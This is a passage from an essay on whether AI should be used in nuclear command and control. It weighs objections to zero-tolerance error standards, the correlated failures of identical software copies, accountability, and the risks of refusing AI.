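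Better models therefore weaken Scharre's premise about novelty but do nothing to supply the missing wars, and they may strengthen his premise about over-trust.

### Objections to zero tolerance

One objection to "zero tolerance" is that a failure rate of zero is unattainable, as Mineiro correctly said in the debate. If the term means a rate of exactly zero, it rules out the existing nuclear command system as well as any AI.

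Aviation's ban on single failures that could cause a catastrophe suggests a more useful way to define tolerable error. A similar rule for nuclear command would require that no sensor, program or report could lead to a launch on its own. Reviewers could look for violations without knowing any probabilities, and they might find some, since an American president can order a launch alone and may have to rely on a single summary.

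Another complaint is that people hold machines to a higher standard than they hold each other. Schneier agrees that people treat deaths caused by computer drivers differently, and expects this to change as they get used to such accidents. On the road, the double standard can lead to more deaths if it keeps out cars that would crash less than human drivers do.

Some of the lower tolerance for error in nuclear command is justified, because copies of a program share their faults. If three officers each wrongly confirm one false alarm in 100, and their mistakes are independent, all three will be wrong together once in a million false alarms. If they were replaced by three copies of a program that is wrong only once in 1,000, each copy would be ten times as reliable as an officer. But given the same data, all three copies would make the same mistake, so the check would fail 1,000 times as often.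 Real officers share training and screens, so the true difference would be smaller.

Responsibility is also harder to assign. Mineiro wanted the human who makes the decision to be accountable for it. But when the moderator asked whether anyone could always trace who was responsible if AI had supplied some of the information, she said no.

The most serious objection is that refusing AI carries risks too. If the yearly risk of accidental war is 0.9%, software that cut it by a tenth would prevent 90,000 expected deaths a year, more than twice the American road toll. Rejecting that software because it still made mistakes would be a terrible decision. *Risk within reason*, a critique of how society manages risk, argues that people often give too much weight to risks of commission and to hard-to-estimate risks from new technologies. Using AI in nuclear command involves both kinds of risk.

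However, the same calculation is also an argument against adopting AI. Software that *raised* the risk by a tenth would cause 90,000 more expected deaths a year, and for most proposed uses nobody has shown whether AI would raise or lower the risk. The simple checks that Scharre accepted in the debate are probably an exception.

A military could test more complicated warning software by running it beside the old program for several years without acting on its output. With about 100 suspicious events a year, as in 1979 and 1980, operators would soon learn whether it raised fewer false alarms. They could also see whether it detected ordinary missile tests. They would still not know how it would classify a real attack, or how much a president with a few minutes to decide would believe it.
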